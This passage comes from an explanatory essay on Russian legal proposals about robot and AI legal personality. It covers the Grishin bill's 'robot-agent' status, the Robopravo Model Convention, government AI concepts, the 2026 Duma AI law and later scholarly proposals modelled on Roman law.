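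Ivanova and colleagues would instead make liability depend on how autonomous a robot is and whether it was working alone or with a person. They think developers and users still control what AI does, so for now humans should be responsible for it. Under the bill, a robot's degree of autonomy makes no difference once it meets the basic definition. If two people owned identical robots and only one had made a declaration, only that owner's liability for the robot's contracts would be limited.

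## What happened to the proposal and to the idea behind it?

Within a year after the bill appeared, Naumov turned from amending the Civil Code to writing general rules for robots. In early 2017 he and Andrey Neznamov, a colleague at Dentons, set up Robopravo, a non-profit research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI. That November Neznamov and Naumov (2017) published the *Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of 42 articles that any country or professional community could adopt voluntarily.

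Twelve of the articles set out safety rules. For example, a robot has to record everything it does in a "black box", and one that physically interacts with people without direct human control needs a "red button" to switch it off. Article 29, on legal personality, allows robots to take part in civil commerce as independent persons, and to own other robots, if the applicable law expressly provides for this.

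This leaves the possibility open without recommending it. A country could follow the Convention whether it enacted the Grishin law or treated every robot as property. Unlike the bill, the Convention doesn't limit the owner's liability. Article 28 makes a robot's creators, and anyone else whose actions can affect whether it follows the rules, responsible for ensuring that it does, unless the law or the circumstances indicate that someone else is responsible.

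Article 8 forbids intelligent robots to harm people, except where the harm is unavoidable and prevents something worse. Presumably this duty falls on the people who build and use the robot rather than on the robot itself. Article 4 addresses the rules to the "subjects of robotics", and the list of these in Article 1 includes researchers, manufacturers, owners, users and public authorities, but not robots.

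A Robopravo spokesman told the news outlet RBC that the Grishin law had given the "push" for the Convention, but that the two texts hardly overlapped in substance. He said the discussion of the bill had raised the question of laws on robotics in general, beyond changes to the Civil Code (Balashova 2017, *The Last Law of Robotics*). The move to general rules fits the four-stage plan, in which amendments to the codes came third, so it wasn't necessarily a retreat.

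Sergey Zhigarev, who chaired the Duma's committee on economic policy, expected the committee to consider the Convention in the first half of 2018. He also sat on Robopravo's expert council, so his interest is weak evidence of wider support in parliament.

The European Parliament took up a similar idea at almost the same time as the bill, asking the European Commission in February 2017 to consider a special status of "electronic person" for the most advanced autonomous robots. Anisimov recounts what followed. Hundreds of scientists, engineers and lawyers signed an open letter objecting that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots, and that the status would let people escape responsibility for their machines. A 2019 resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics no longer mentioned a special status. In October 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems had neither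 legal personality nor human consciousness, and that there was no need to make them persons. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead puts duties on the people and companies that supply and use AI. The Parliament had only asked the Commission to study an option, whereas Dentons had drafted rules, but the Parliament did at least reach a clear answer.

### The government's approach

In August 2020 the Russian government approved a *Concept for the Development of Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Technologies until 2024* (Russian government, 2020), mainly to encourage the development and use of these technologies. The government considered that the current state of the technology called for gradual refinement of liability rules, not radical change. It wanted more work on who should be liable for highly autonomous systems, on no-fault liability, and on insurance and compensation funds.

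Legal personality appears in neither the section on liability nor the government's list of conceptual problems without a clear solution, although that list includes the legal "delegation" of decisions to AI. The government therefore avoided the question there rather than rejecting the idea. Still, asking which persons will be responsible for a system's actions seems to assume that the system itself will not be.

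Some of the ethical principles in the 2020 concept closely resemble the Convention. Article 7 of the Convention forbids people to create robots capable of deliberately harming a human being on their own initiative, and the government proposed restricting such systems in almost the same words. Both texts also put human safety above the other aims of development. Principles like these were fairly common by then, but the government may have borrowed them from the Convention while leaving out Article 29.

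Two later works by Naumov do little to show whether he had changed his mind about robot-agents. According to Rybin's *Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence in the Light of the Concepts of Roman Law* (2025), Naumov and E. V. Tytyuk defined AI in 2018 as a program or algorithm that processes information, acts autonomously and can teach itself. Unlike the bill, this definition doesn't require a separate physical device. But calling AI a program doesn't decide whether a legislature could make it a person, especially for someone who accepts the fiction theory.

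Naumov was the first-named of four leaders of *Legal Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues, 2021), a report from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow on research its institute for digital law carried out in 2020. So he was still working on the regulation of AI, but his role in the report isn't evidence for or against robot-agents.

There is even less evidence about Vladislav Arkhipov. He spoke alongside Naumov and Neznamov at a St Petersburg forum on robotics and AI in November 2017, but he did not co-write the Convention. At the time of the forum, Naumov still wanted to leave open the possibility of treating robots as persons. It is unclear whether either man has changed his position since then.

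### Russian law in 2026

In August 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development had a draft of a new concept, running to 2030. *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* (2025) lists among its principles respect for people's autonomy and free will and "preventing anthropomorphization of technologies". This comes closer to rejecting robot personality, but it doesn't strictly rule out robot-agents. Arkhipov and Naumov had modelled the status of robot-agents on that of companies, which are legal persons even though no one treats them as human.

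The Duma passed a government bill on AI the following summer. In June, *Many of Business's Fears Were Heard* (BFM.ru, 2026) described a new version of the bill as much softer and focused on foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many different tasks. The Duma held the first reading on 7 July. *The State Duma Has Passed a Law Supporting Artificial Intelligence* (Kapranov, 2026) reported that all three readings were complete by the next day.

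The version at first reading defined AI as a "set of technological solutions" that can imitate human cognitive functions and match or exceed the results of human intellectual work. It defined a large foundation model as a computer program with at least a billion parameters, according to the Moskva news agency's *The State Duma Has Approved a Bill to Support AI Development* (2026). Both definitions fit an object of law much better than a subject of law.

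Kulikov and Kapranov (2026) explain in *The State Duma Has Passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence*, published in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, that the law is a framework of general concepts and principles. Rules on what robots are entitled to do and who is liable for harm they cause are still to come. They joke, borrowing from Dostoevsky, that a neural network is no longer a "trembling creature" but "has the right", though the law's definitions give a model no rights of its own.

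When the Duma passed the law, it still needed the upper house's approval and the president's signature. If it received both, it would take effect in September 2026, and some provisions would follow on 1 March 2027 (Izvestia, 2026, *The State Duma Has Passed a Law Regulating AI Technologies*).

Without special liability rules, the ordinary ones apply. According to Anisimov, a robot remains property under these rules, and Article 1079 makes the holder of a dangerous robot liable for accidents, much as it would have under the Grishin law. The shop with the delivery robot would also owe the parcel depot its full rent, because the robot could not be a party to the lease.

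The state has broadly followed the order that Arkhipov and Naumov recommended, with a national AI strategy in 2019 and then a framework law in 2026. But they wanted that law to classify robots, whereas it mainly covers software without a body, which their bill left out.

### Later proposals for a limited status

Legal scholars meanwhile kept looking for a legal status between property and full person. Filipova and Koroteev (2023), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, reject giving AI a status like that of a human being, partly because the law doesn't make consciousness the test even for people, since someone in a coma keeps full legal personality. They see more promise in treating AI as a kind of juridical person, but object that the will of a company always comes from human beings and that an AI system has no organisational unity.

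Filipova and Koroteev think "gradient" personality has the best chance, a term they take from Diana Mocanu, a researcher at the University of Leuven. A legislature would choose particular rights and duties for particular purposes, instead of granting or refusing personality as a whole. They discuss the Grishin law at length under this heading. They describe it as dividing robots into objects of law and quasi-subjects, and criticise it for leaving out AI without a body.

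In their own version, Filipova and Koroteev would add AI systems to the list of objects in the Civil Code and treat some of them as "electronic agents" with a few rights and duties. Virtual systems could qualify as well as robots, and a human being would ultimately answer for what the agent did. This last condition removes the main effect of the bill. If the shop has to pay whatever its robot can't, the depot recovers all its rent, but it is harder to see what the robot's own status adds. They acknowledge that separate property is the most difficult question for electronic agents.

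They are also less confident than the government had been about existing liability law. They quote Kharitonova and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that AI systems were becoming more autonomous and being put to more uses, so it was no longer absolutely certain that radical changes were unnecessary.

Gribanov and Belkanov (2024), in *De servitus nova*, start from a trading accident. In 2012 an automated system at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, and the US regulator fined it $12 million. Gribanov and Belkanov argue that a program which makes transactions without an express command has legal capacity, but that it lacks legal personality because it depends on an algorithm.

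Arkhipov and Naumov compare AI to the Roman slave, who could perform legal acts without being a subject of law. From the jurist Gaius they derive five principles for AI. Its acts create rights and duties for the operator, and whatever it acquires goes to the operator or to someone the operator names. If the operator isn't the owner, the AI may do only what the owner has expressly allowed, and the owner normally bears the risk of failing to program that limit.

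These rules would give creditors someone to sue, but the Knight Capital case is a poor argument for a new category, because the firm bore the loss and paid the fine under existing law. If a program never holds a right or duty itself, saying it has legal capacity changes very little. The commentary to the 2005 United Nations convention had reached much the same result without giving programs any legal capacity.

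Rybin uses a different part of Roman law. A master could give a slave some property to manage, called a *peculium*, and was liable for the slave's dealings only up to its value. This is very close to the bill's limit on liability for a robot-agent's contracts, though Rybin doesn't discuss the bill. "Treat AI like a Roman slave" is therefore an incomplete proposal, because it can lead either to limited liability or to Gribanov and Belkanov's rule that the operator is liable for everything.

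Rybin prefers to hold the manufacturer responsible for harm, since manufacturers control the technology more than users do. He would also make liability depend on what the manufacturer knew or should have known, because even developers may be unable to predict an opaque system. That seems fair to the developer, but it could leave an injured pedestrian without compensation in the very cases that prompted the debate.

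Anisimov is more sceptical. After comparing Russia, the European Union, the United States and China, he concludes that no country has given legal personality to robots with AI. He dismisses as symbolic the citizenship that Saudi Arabia gave the robot Sophia in 2017. One of his arguments against personality is that a robot has no interests of its own to protect, any more than a food processor does. This argument is stronger against giving robots rights for their own sake than against the robot-agent, whose status would serve the people who own it and trade with it.

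He does leave room for a future compromise. A robot might take part in commerce or manage an insurance fund while an authorised person or organisation supervised it, much as a guardian would.

### Citation and influence

Filipova and Koroteev cite Arkhipov and Naumov's *Zakon* article for a proposal to treat advanced AI as a special kind of property, "capable of acting autonomously". Rybin cites the same article for the view that AI fits best into the category of juridical persons. He replies that one shared feature, being a legal fiction, is not enough to bring AI under Article 48 of the Civil Code. Both readings have some basis, because the bill kept most robots as property and modelled robot-agents on companies.

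Gribanov and Belkanov quote the bill's definition of a robot-agent as an example of the view that AI can have legal personality. They take it from the *SPIIRAS Proceedings* article, but write that the bill was introduced in the Duma in 2016. The claim about the Duma is probably a mistake, since Arkhipov and Naumov present the text in that article as a starting point for debate. Anisimov cites neither Arkhipov nor Naumov, but cites several scholars who discuss the bill.

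Citations like these show that the bill became a standard example, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Filipova and Koroteev take the idea of gradient personality from Mocanu and their definition of a quasi-subject from Channov, while the other two proposals rest on Roman law. The Robopravo spokesman's account of the Convention and the use of the bill's vocabulary by others are better evidence of influence. Gadzhiev, a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court, used the term "robot-agent" in the title of a 2018 article on whether such a robot was a person.

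The Grishin law's influence on legislation is much harder to find. The definition of AI in the 2026 bill closely follows one in a 2020 federal law on an AI experiment in Moscow, and nothing in it seems to come from the Grishin law.
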